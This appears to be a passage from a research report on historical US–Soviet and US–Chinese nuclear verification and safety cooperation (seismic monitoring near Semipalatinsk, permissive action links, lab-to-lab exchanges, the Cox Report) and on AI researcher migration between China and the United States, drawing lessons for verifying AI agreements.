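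Analysts could also reduce random error by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic waves. If one method is accurate to within a factor *K*, then *n* independent methods of equal quality are together accurate to within *K*<sup>1/√*n*</sup>. Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.5. However, combining methods does not remove a bias that affects every measurement at a site. To correct such a bias, the Americans needed a Soviet explosion of known yield. Under the treaty, they would receive such data once both countries had ratified it, but senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted the measurements. Even with the data, the Americans would have had to take the Soviet government's word for the yields.

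### Instruments near Semipalatinsk

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group founded by lawyers, had never done seismology. On 28 May 1986 its chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, represented by Yevgeny Velikhov. The American government was not a party to it. The agreement provided for three monitoring stations around each country's main test site, with scientists from both countries working on them. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million. The group hired seismologists from several universities, and the Scripps Institution in San Diego installed and ran the stations.

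Both partners had political aims. The NRDC wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a complete test ban. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and wanted Reagan to do the same. The Academy offered access even though, according to Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry responsible for nuclear weapons opposed monitoring agreements with the United States at the time. Their history of the project draws on Soviet institute reports and interviews with participants.

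The Americans installed about a dozen seismic devices in early July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). The three stations, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, were 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site. The Soviets provided maps and geological data but kept the visitors out of the site. In 1987 the teams replaced the original portable instruments with more sensitive ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there was less background vibration.

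During the Soviet moratorium there were no nuclear explosions to record, so the scientists studied background vibration and blasts at nearby mines. When the Soviets prepared to resume testing in February 1987, they ordered the Americans to turn off their equipment, withholding the signals that would have been most useful for measuring yields. The order was for at least three days, according to NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing*. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* reported that Americans staffed only one of the three stations and Soviets ran the other two.

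The teams instead set off three chemical charges of their own, of about 10, 20 and 10 tons, on 2 and 3 September 1987. The largest, on the test site, blew out of the ground and, by Khalturin and colleagues' figures, produced a weaker signal than the smaller ones. The stations recorded all three clearly. Amramina and Pilipenko write that the recording pen began to move two minutes before one scheduled explosion. Many of those present thought the charge had gone off early, but a seismologist from San Diego recognised the signal as a distant earthquake.

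The results suggested that three stations at this distance could reliably detect explosions as small as 10 tons. This strengthened the case that inspectors with stations inside the country could monitor a much stricter treaty. But a government might still hide a small test by muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity. Experts disagreed on whether, allowing for such evasion, a good network inside the Soviet Union could reliably monitor tests down to 1 kiloton or only down to 10 kilotons.

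The experiments also confirmed that seismic waves weakened less in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. Amramina and Pilipenko acknowledge that specialists already knew most of this, and think the main achievement was demonstrating it to politicians and the public. More of it may have been new to some Soviet scientists, because censors had been cutting articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals, even those that defended the Soviet Union.

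The Soviet side also gained some technology, which improved its ability to measure explosions but not to make them. An institute report from 1986 rated the best Soviet seismic equipment as roughly equal to the American equipment in performance but well behind in technology and readiness for use. To catch up, Soviet engineers adapted a digital recording system they were already developing.

### The dispute over Nevada

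In November 1986 three Soviet seismologists came to the United States to choose sites for the stations around the Nevada test site. The State Department would not let them enter Nevada. According to the NRDC, the administration would grant access only if they watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the government's preferred method for measuring yields. Reagan had made Moscow a similar offer in April, which the Soviets had not accepted. The Soviets said these seismologists were the wrong people to judge CORRTEX. Attending a test would also have been awkward while Gorbachev was urging the United States to stop testing.

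The Soviet visitors had to choose the sites from material that their American colleagues supplied. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who had conceived the project, complained that Americans had more freedom to do this research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States. He was right about access to the region around the test sites, although he was hardly neutral and the Soviets had also kept Americans off their test site itself. In that respect the United States was the more restrictive host, the reverse of the usual complaint about reciprocity.

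The dispute only delayed the project. The American stations began operating in early 1988, two in Nevada and one at Deep Springs, California. At Deep Springs, a Soviet team installed its own equipment beside the American instruments. According to the Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*, the scientists exploded 10 tons of TNT under Nevada's Black Rock Desert on 29 April to match the Soviet blasts.

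### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments had meanwhile planned a test of their own. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* explains that specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help diplomats resolve the argument over the 1974 treaty. They proposed measuring one nuclear explosion at each country's test site with both sides' methods. The foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed an agreement to do this in 1988.

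To use CORRTEX, technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and the rate of shortening shows how fast the shock wave is expanding. Analysts can calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The Reagan administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. However, it depends on careful placement. For a bomb of about 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance to the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

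CORRTEX required many more people at the test site than the NRDC project did. The Los Angeles Times article *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that 34 American technicians were preparing at the Soviet site and that six Soviet scientists had been at the Nevada site during three American tests.

The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 (Reagan Library 1988). According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Soviet seismic stations far from the site measured 140 kilotons. American officials said the test had been legal, while the Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the Americans' preferred method had registered an American violation.

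One explosion could not show which method was better, because the two results agreed within their margins of error. But the American government now argued that a reading slightly above 150 kilotons did not prove cheating, the same argument seismologists had long made about Soviet tests.

The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In a statement issued the same day, also in the Reagan Library, Reagan declared that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective, though there had been little time for analysis. Washington refused to publish the explosion's yield or the yields that the Soviets had disclosed to it for five earlier tests. A Soviet official reportedly said that Moscow had suggested publishing the results of the joint experiment. Amramina and Pilipenko write that specialists from both countries used these results to show that no test at Semipalatinsk had exceeded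 the limit, but outsiders could not check the measurements.

More evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Measurements from Norway, available for four of the more recent tests, matched the published yields to within about 30%. Four tests are a small sample, and the yields came from the Soviet side, but the result fits the view that well-calibrated seismic stations could measure yields about as well as CORRTEX.

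In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" them. A new protocol to the treaty followed in June, allowing on-site measurements and inspections as well as the use of three seismic stations in the country conducting the test. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and it entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test in October, so the new procedures were never needed for a Soviet test.

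### Why measurement could settle the question

The two sides were arguing about one number for each explosion, its yield. Neither could hide the seismic waves, and each could bring equipment it trusted. They could also compare two methods of measuring yield that had different sources of error. Anyone proposing a way to verify AI agreements would need to find something as easy to measure.

A bomb's yield also reveals little about how the bomb works. Seismic stations hundreds of kilometres away could estimate it without anyone seeing the device. CORRTEX, the most accurate method, was more intrusive because its accuracy depended partly on where the bomb sat inside its container and on the materials around it. Using it therefore required more disclosure, though still much less than revealing the bomb's design.

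Yet the scientific evidence on Soviet compliance had been fairly clear for years before the visits. Many of the people who argued that the Soviets were complying had a stake in the debate. Paine worked for the NRDC, which also recruited Evernden as a specialist, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons and had good reason to want testing to continue, had also found no evidence of cheating. Its director told Congress so in 1985, but the accusations continued.

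Van der Vink and Paine think officials kept the dispute going to avoid a complete test ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban, gave this view some support when he wrote in 1988 that some people in the government regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as "virtues". The method works only if inspectors know about a test in advance, so it could not help to enforce a ban on all tests, and the time spent on it was taken from work on monitoring one.

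### The effect of the political thaw

Better relations may have led to both the visits and the treaty's approval. A member of the Soviet delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that Moscow was not prepared to accept very strict monitoring in 1974. Gorbachev was willing to, and he needed to convince Americans that he was serious. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reported that the governments announced new talks on testing in September 1987, at the same meetings where they agreed in principle to ban intermediate-range missiles. A Soviet official later told Paine that Moscow had gone along with American policy on testing so as "not to offend" Washington while seeking larger agreements.

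Gorbachev's rise probably explains why Americans could work near Semipalatinsk in 1986, but Moscow had been willing to accept an American seismic station before he took power. In 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, the United States proposed to put one at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets agreed a few months later. Washington then withdrew the offer because the equipment fell under new controls on technology exports, imposed in response to the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1987, with relations improving, the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 stations in the Soviet Union, even as it complained that seismologists had no data from there.

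The NRDC project probably contributed little to the treaty's approval. The official experiment grew out of an offer Reagan had made before the private agreement, and it tested the method that most seismologists in the project thought inferior. The project had more influence in Congress. The NRDC says the project led the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, although negotiators dropped the measure before it became law.

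The clearest legacy of the work at the test site was permanent monitoring. After the Soviet Union showed it would accept foreign instruments, a consortium of American universities negotiated a larger programme with the Soviet Academy. The programme began in April 1988, with the US Geological Survey as a partner. By 1993 it had 11 stations working in the former Soviet Union, and a similar number in the United States were sending data to Russia.

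## Sharing nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing

The seismologists in Kazakhstan could measure a bomb's explosion from hundreds of kilometres away, but helping a rival make its bombs safer is harder because the two sides may have to discuss what is inside them. American officials faced this problem in the 1960s, when they decided how much to tell the Soviet Union about a new lock for nuclear weapons, and again in the 1980s and 1990s, when Chinese weapons scientists asked for similar help.

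### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The designs are secret, but Bellovin (2004) pieced together the public evidence in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. Several sources suggest that a PAL interrupts the electrical path to the detonators until someone enters the code. The lock has to block a path that every detonation needs, and a tamper-resistant skin makes it hard to wire around it.

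The first PALs were electromechanical, and some weapons had only combination locks. Newer PALs use a microprocessor and codes of 6 or 12 digits, and they permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so a thief who got ten guesses, for example, would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of arming the bomb.

A PAL guards against people setting off a weapon without permission. Protection against accidents depends more on the design of the bomb. A weapon is "one-point safe" if detonating its high explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. Designers can also choose insensitive explosives, which are less likely to go off in a fire or a crash.

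The United States developed PALs because it did not fully trust its allies, or all of its own officers, with the weapons it kept in Europe. President Kennedy ordered their installation there in June 1962 (Executive Office of the President, *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). According to a supporting memorandum, the locks would give "probably decisive" protection against "individual psychotics". American commanders worried that they would make weapons less reliable, and installation was slow. Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974.

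A country with PALs has a clear reason to want its rival to have them too. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have killed millions of Americans and started a war that neither government wanted. But locks can also make a government more willing to deploy its weapons or put them on alert. American generals came to accept PALs because the locks let them put weapons near the front with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The political scientist Dan Caldwell wrote in 1987 that Kennedy's officials thought Soviet leaders had held back from a full missile alert during the Cuban crisis of October 1962 partly because they lacked confidence in their own controls. If those officials were right, better locks might have made Soviet leaders more willing to order one.

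### What American officials told Moscow

Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, decided that Soviet leaders should know about the American system. On 19 December 1962, one of McNamara's assistants, John McNaughton, described it in general terms at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. Caldwell reports that American scientists, with the administration's approval, also explained it to Soviet scientists at the 1963 Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik.

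The Americans had shared the idea of the lock, known as a permissive action link (PAL), and the reasons for having one, but not the engineering that made it hard to bypass. In 1965 a presidential committee under Roswell Gilpatric recommended that the United States consider helping the Soviet Union, Britain and France with safety devices. A censor removed another item from the public version of this recommendation. Caldwell thought it was probably the PAL, because a committee member recalled discussing PALs for other nuclear powers.

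American negotiators were ready to say more during the talks that led to a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. One of them, Sidney Graybeal, told Caldwell that the Americans did not do so because the Soviets showed no interest. Bellovin describes what was probably the same episode as an American offer that the Soviets declined because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". Military officers, the KGB and political officers shared control of Soviet weapons.

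The Soviet Union eventually installed its own locks. In the 1980s Marshal Vladimir Tolubko, the commander of its strategic rocket forces, wrote that modern Soviet missiles had similar automatic controls. American officials may have given Soviet engineers the idea or helped them argue for it. But Soviet leaders had always worried about disobedient officers, and they could have installed the locks for that reason alone.

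### The Chinese request

Harold Agnew, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory until 1979, visited China's test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. The fullest account is Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker reports that Agnew's hosts wanted help with PALs and that Agnew took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the laboratory programmes with Russia and China, so he knows the subject well but is also defending his own work.

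The argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred the United States from sharing weapon locks with China looks weak. The treaty forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to get them. China had tested a bomb in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so it counted as a nuclear-weapon state. A lock would have given Chinese leaders more control over bombs they already had. American atomic energy law, which restricts sharing weapon design data, was a more serious obstacle.

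Chinese scientists raised weapon safety again in the 1990s. In a 1994 paper for the Department, Hecker and his colleagues judged that China relied on careful handling to prevent accidents because its warheads were apparently not one-point safe and did not use insensitive explosives. They also thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs. Hecker recommended working with the Chinese on weapon safety, but the State Department limited the new programme to guarding nuclear material and preventing the spread of weapons. He writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

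### Ding's explanation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that whether one nuclear power can help another depends on how the safety technology is transferred, as well as on a shared interest in safety. If the technology is simple, a speech or an article can convey the general idea and the rival's engineers can work out the rest. Complex technology also requires tacit knowledge, and therefore close contact with people who have built it. Such contact can expose either side's weapon designs, and the recipient may fear that the helper will learn how to disable its bombs. Ding therefore expects complex technology to pass only between scientific communities that already trust each other.

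The Soviet case fits the first half of his argument, because a lock of the early 1960s was simple enough for a description to be useful, and that description revealed almost nothing about an American warhead. China's request fits the second half. The idea was public by 1982, so the Chinese were presumably asking for the engineering, which had moved deeper inside the weapon.

However, the officials who refused China cited the law and the danger of espionage, so they might have refused even if the technology had been easy to separate from weapon design. The two governments did not trust each other, although by 1994 Americans from Los Alamos had been meeting Chinese weapon designers for more than a decade and the two groups seem to have got on well.

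Pakistan is another of Ding's cases. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which draws lessons from PALs for AI, agrees that a lack of earlier contact hindered cooperation with Pakistan. But it reports that American policymakers also feared better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. That would have been a reason to refuse even if the scientists had known each other well.

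### Guarding nuclear material in Russia

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving Russia with an enormous stock of plutonium and highly enriched uranium and little money to guard it. Soviet security had relied on closed cities, armed guards and heavy surveillance of staff. These measures had worked well against outsiders but were less suited to catching an unpaid employee who walked out with a few hundred grams of uranium. Staff at many sites did not know exactly how much material they had.

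In February 1992 the directors of Russia's two weapon design laboratories visited their American counterparts, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Hecker and Livermore's director went to Russia later that month. The scientists began with basic research, including experiments that used explosives to produce very strong pulses of electric current. Meanwhile, official talks on securing nuclear material moved slowly because Russian officials did not want American officials inside their sites. In 1994 Charles Curtis, a senior official at the Department of Energy, backed a plan for the American laboratories to work directly with the Russian institutes instead.

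They first demonstrated modern equipment at the Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory and the Kurchatov Institute, a civilian research centre in Moscow, and later extended the work to other sites. They put radiation detectors at exits to catch anyone carrying uranium or plutonium out, and added cameras, alarms and electronic locks. Computer systems and measuring instruments let staff check that the material on the shelves matched the records. Russian institutes did much of the work under contract, which also gave their scientists an income.

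Hecker thinks it made sense to start with basic research, because it built the trust that made talks about security possible. The two groups also met as equals. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so neither laboratory had to teach the other how to do nuclear weapons work. People had to work together for years inside sensitive sites to install such systems and learn to run them, which supports Ding's argument.

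But the Russians also badly needed the money. Congress had begun paying for the security of former Soviet weapons in 1991, and by late 1994 about $1.27 billion was available for the whole effort. Trust probably determined which Americans gained access to the sites and how soon, but it might have achieved much less without funding. The work was also safer to share than a permissive action link (PAL). A detector at a door reveals something about where a country keeps its uranium but nothing about how it builds a warhead. The joint explosives research was closer to weapons science, although the Russians already had long experience with it.

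### Chinese weapon scientists at Los Alamos

Contacts with Chinese nuclear scientists began earlier. In July 1978 a Chinese delegation toured the unclassified parts of Los Alamos, and visits became more frequent after the United States and China established diplomatic relations in January 1979. That month Agnew had dinner in Washington with a physicist he knew as K. C. Wang, unaware that the man, Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

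Yang Fujia, another member of the 1978 delegation, was the main go-between. He was a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai and had close ties to the weapons programme. He arranged Agnew's trip to Lop Nur. In 1988 he brought five scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, to Los Alamos. One was Yu Min, often called the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb.

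American intelligence benefited from these contacts too. Agnew took home pieces of rock from the test site for Los Alamos to use in its seismic work on Chinese tests. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in June 1990 worked in intelligence analysis, and Hecker writes that the Chinese knew this. When a Chinese group asked to see the Nevada test site in return in 1994, the Department of Energy refused. The Americans had received more access than they gave, as they had with the Soviet seismologists in 1986.

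From 1984, when China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, American laboratories trained Chinese specialists in safeguards, the methods of measuring and tracking nuclear material so that nobody can divert it unnoticed. By July 1994, five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories. Sun Zuxun, who led this group, had also spent a year at a Los Alamos particle accelerator. According to Hecker, the group founded China's safeguards system and first applied it at the country's two nuclear power plants. This is a much clearer transfer of a safety norm than anything in the general exchanges with the Soviet Union, and it came from long visits by people whose job at home was to apply the training.

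When Hecker visited the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory near Beijing, in March 1994, he found security "lax or non-existent". In October he and four colleagues saw the weapons academy's main site at Mianyang. China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week, but he learned of it only later.

### The exchange of 1995 to 1998

The State Department approved a formal programme in July 1994, and a Chinese steering group began meeting the Americans in 1995. Nancy Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory, and described the programme in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Officials from six American agencies oversaw the contacts but did not take part. Unlike the Russian programme, this one sent no money abroad, and each side contributed its own equipment and staff.

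The largest project was a demonstration of how to protect nuclear material, held at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in the summer of 1998. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans supplied intrusion sensors, a computer that controlled entry and alarms, and accounting software. The organisers wanted to show Chinese officials how the parts worked as one system. Scientists from both countries had already worked together on the technical specifications.

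A workshop on export controls in August 1997 also went well. Eighteen scientists made the 28-hour trip from Mianyang to Beijing to hear how American laboratories helped the US government decide which nuclear goods to control. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week. The workshop cannot have caused them, but it may have helped the academy claim a part in enforcing them. One of its representatives told the Americans that "the government has to listen to us."

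The Chinese institutes refused some proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested jointly recording seismic signals from mines in both countries, much as the NRDC's seismologists had done in Kazakhstan. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might help outsiders work out the yields of past explosions. The weapons academy said the work was outside its field.

Hecker was also disappointed because he had wanted the programme to begin with basic science, as in Russia, and then move on to weapon safety. He writes that Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapon designers because of the oversight and the narrow list of topics. The controls that made leaks less likely also prevented the kind of contact that Ding argues is needed to share complex safety technology.

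### The Cox Report and Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead carried by submarines. In 1998 the House set up a committee under the Republican congressman Christopher Cox to investigate satellite and missile technology, and that October the committee took up the nuclear allegations. It completed a classified report in January 1999 and published a censored version in May.

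The chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design* alleges that China stole classified information on seven American warheads and that this helped it build and test its own modern weapons. The chapter lists "extensive interactions" with scientists from the American laboratories as one of the ways China collected information, along with espionage and reading unclassified publications.

By then the *New York Times* had reported, on 6 March 1999, that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government named him as Wen Ho Lee and announced that the laboratory had fired him. A grand jury indicted Lee in December for moving large amounts of restricted weapon data to an insecure computer. Prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to China, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement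 without bail by arguing that his release could upset the nuclear balance.

The case collapsed in September 2000, when Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information and the judge released him with an apology. The *Times* conceded that month that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker, who directed the laboratory during some of the years in question, still considers Lee's security violations egregious. Leaving the data unprotected was dangerous, but nobody has shown that China received them from Lee.

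American officials discouraged further contact after the Cox Report, and the Chinese government cut off the Department of Energy's laboratories altogether.

### The replies to the report

Scholars at Stanford University argued that the Cox committee got some important facts wrong and made alarming claims without showing how much China had learned from spying and how much from open sources. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* disputes the suggestion that weapon scientists had met without supervision, and argues that "elaborate controls" were in place from the start and that the exchange had only begun to produce benefits. Prindle described the government oversight before the scandal broke, and that account supports the point about controls.

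The most authoritative assessment came from a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence in April 1999. It confirmed that China had obtained classified weapon information through espionage, including basic design information on several modern warheads. The panel thought this had probably sped up Chinese work by showing designers which approaches to pursue. It judged that they had more likely used the information in their own designs than copied American ones, and it saw no effect yet on China's deployed weapons. It also urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they might have value for safety. The Cox committee was therefore right that China had stolen secrets, but it went beyond the evidence on how much they had helped China.

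### Whether secrets leaked through the exchange

No public evidence shows that classified information reached China through the exchange of 1995 to 1998. The most serious loss seems to have had another source. The best reason to think so is that the informant produced his evidence about the W88 in 1995, and the joint workshops began in 1996. Another reason is that the exchange dealt with vaults, alarms and export rules, which have little to do with warhead design. But the government had never definitively assessed the risks and benefits of scientific visits to the laboratories, so a smaller leak could have gone unnoticed.

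The earlier, looser contacts are harder to clear of leaking secrets. In 1997 the physicist Peter Lee (no relation to Wen Ho Lee) admitted that on a 1985 trip to China, while he worked at Los Alamos, he had given Chinese scientists classified information about using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions. That was a real loss through scientific contact, but it was not part of the later exchange, which had far more supervision.

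Hecker's own account contains a better argument for caution than the Cox Report does. He believes that Chinese visitors cared less about particular weapons than about how American laboratories worked, and that this knowledge lasts much longer than any design secret. He says that scientists trained in the West taught China's weapons academy to tie experiments closely to computer codes, and that the academy rebuilt itself on the American model. If he is right, contact strengthened China's weapons programme without anyone breaking the law. But ending the laboratory exchange could not have prevented this, because Chinese scientists also learned these methods at American universities and from published descriptions.

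Ending it also didn't keep China from making its warheads safer or more advanced. Chinese designers claimed that their last test, in July 1996, showed that a device with insensitive explosives worked. They did this on their own, and the same series of tests helped them develop smaller, lighter warheads.

### Contact after 1999

In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the agency overseeing the American weapons laboratories, wrote to propose resuming the exchange. General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in the Chinese programme, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Brooks could get agreement in Washington that it had been legal, but not that it had benefited both sides. The Cox Report had also hurt the Chinese scientists, whose families and friends began to think their achievements were stolen. A colleague of Qian's told Hecker that this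 was why the general would not give way.

Civilian work recovered, and American laboratories and Chinese civilian institutes held another demonstration in May 2005. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. The two governments agreed in 2011 to build a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker, by then at Stanford, also ran workshops with analysts from the weapons academy's Beijing institute from 2014 to 2020, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). The workshops covered nuclear terrorism and other dangers that the two sides could discuss without revealing anything about their warheads.

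It is uncertain how far better practice reached the Chinese military. Hecker believes it spread from the civilian institutes to all Chinese nuclear sites, but he admits the Americans cannot be sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it.

The official exchange between the weapons laboratories never resumed. The Russian and Chinese weapons institutes began working together in about 1992 and were still doing so in 2020, mostly on science relevant to weapons. American and Chinese officials have also stopped working together on civilian nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group. In July 2026, NTI held a meeting of unofficial experts from both countries at the training centre their governments had opened together ten years earlier (NTI 2026).

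## Movement of AI researchers between China and the United States

Soviet scientists came to the United States under quotas and were supposed to go home afterwards. Chinese AI researchers have mostly come as graduate students, under no exchange agreement, and many have stayed to work. Ambrose (2025), in *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students*, put the number of Chinese students in the country at about 277,000, whereas IREX and its predecessor brought about 1,770 Soviets over 25 years.

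### Where the leading researchers work

The best figures come from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors whose papers the conference accepted in 2025. It counts researchers as Chinese if they took their first degree in China, so a student who left Shanghai at eighteen to study at Berkeley counts as American.

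| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

China now educates and employs more of these researchers than any other country, but the United States still depends heavily on people who studied in China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites an earlier Paulson Institute estimate that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations came from China. Carnegie found that the share rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, so it is probably a little over 40% now, if the two counts are comparable.

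Chinese AI researchers who already have jobs in the United States mostly stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 Chinese-educated researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. The sample is small, but the result fits older surveys, which found that 80 to 90% of Chinese science and engineering doctoral graduates were still in the United States ten years after graduating.

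The ten who went to China included five professors and two company founders. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. In the East German espionage records, a few good items produced most of the economic gain, and the same may be true of returning researchers. It is hard to say how much Yang's American training contributed to Kimi, because he was already a strong graduate of Tsinghua University when he left China.

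China also depends less on returnees than it used to. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford, which found that China now produces researchers who work on frontier models and have never trained, worked or published abroad. So turning away a Chinese student in 2026 probably denies China less than it would have ten years ago.

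### What the 30-to-1 figure counts

In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every one who had made the opposite journey. The Straits Times reprinted the article as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Readers could easily take the ratio to mean that 30 people moved to the United States in 2025 for each person who moved to China, and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described the single researcher as having "made the reverse move".

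The ratio comes from Carnegie, which explains the equivalent figure for 2022 as 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China. So the ratio almost certainly compares everyone who studied in one country and now works in the other, whenever they moved, rather than only those who moved in 2025.

Carnegie's figures for national gains and losses support this reading. Carnegie reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025". Its sample covered roughly 10,270 people, about 40% of all authors. About 3,490 of them (34%) worked in the United States, and about 1,335 (13%) had American first degrees. The difference, 2,155, nearly equals the reported gain, so the gain must have built up over many years.

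The ratio also does not count returning researchers separately, although they matter most in the argument over leakage. Yang has a Chinese first degree and works in China, so he would look like someone who never moved. When researchers like him go home, the ratio falls because fewer are left in the United States, but it would also fall if fewer had moved there. The ratio is more useful as a measure of China's difficulty in recruiting foreigners, since it shows that few people educated in America work in China.

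The fall from 46 to 30 since 2022 suggests the imbalance is shrinking. However, IANS notes that many of the researchers in the study chose to study or work in the United States years ago, so the figures may not yet reflect recent visa restrictions.

### American limits

In May 2020, President Trump imposed the broadest American restriction specific to Chinese researchers. He suspended visas for graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* (Burke, 2021) reports that the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas under the rule by the autumn of 2020. Officials did not clearly define support, and most major Chinese universities have some military links, so applicants could not easily tell whether the rule covered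 them. It may have discouraged many whom officials would have admitted. Carnegie still cites the rule as a likely reason why more Chinese researchers stay in China.

The 2020 rule is cruder than the method the Cold War committees used. It depends on where an applicant has studied or worked, whereas the committees looked at what each visitor planned to study and where. The rule is easier to apply to hundreds of thousands of people, but it will exclude some harmless applicants and admit some risky ones from universities with no known military ties.

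In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or studying in critical fields. His department would not say which fields. The policy had become less clear by August, when Trump was saying he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

The argument over students is much like the one over Soviet visitors. Ambrose quotes Senator Jim Risch, who said that Chinese students "get debriefed" when they go home and that each is an agent of the Communist Party. Maria Zuber of MIT replied that she knew of no evidence that pressure on students' families had caused a significant loss of scientific information. She favoured narrow limits, such as MIT's refusal to take postdoctoral researchers from seven Chinese universities with close military ties. Her argument has the same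 weakness as the reassuring findings of 1982, because students who take home knowledge in their heads leave little evidence of it.

In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for one year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Later guidance exempted most people already in the country on another visa. The charge therefore made it much more expensive to hire a researcher directly from Beijing but did less to deter companies from hiring Chinese graduates of American universities.

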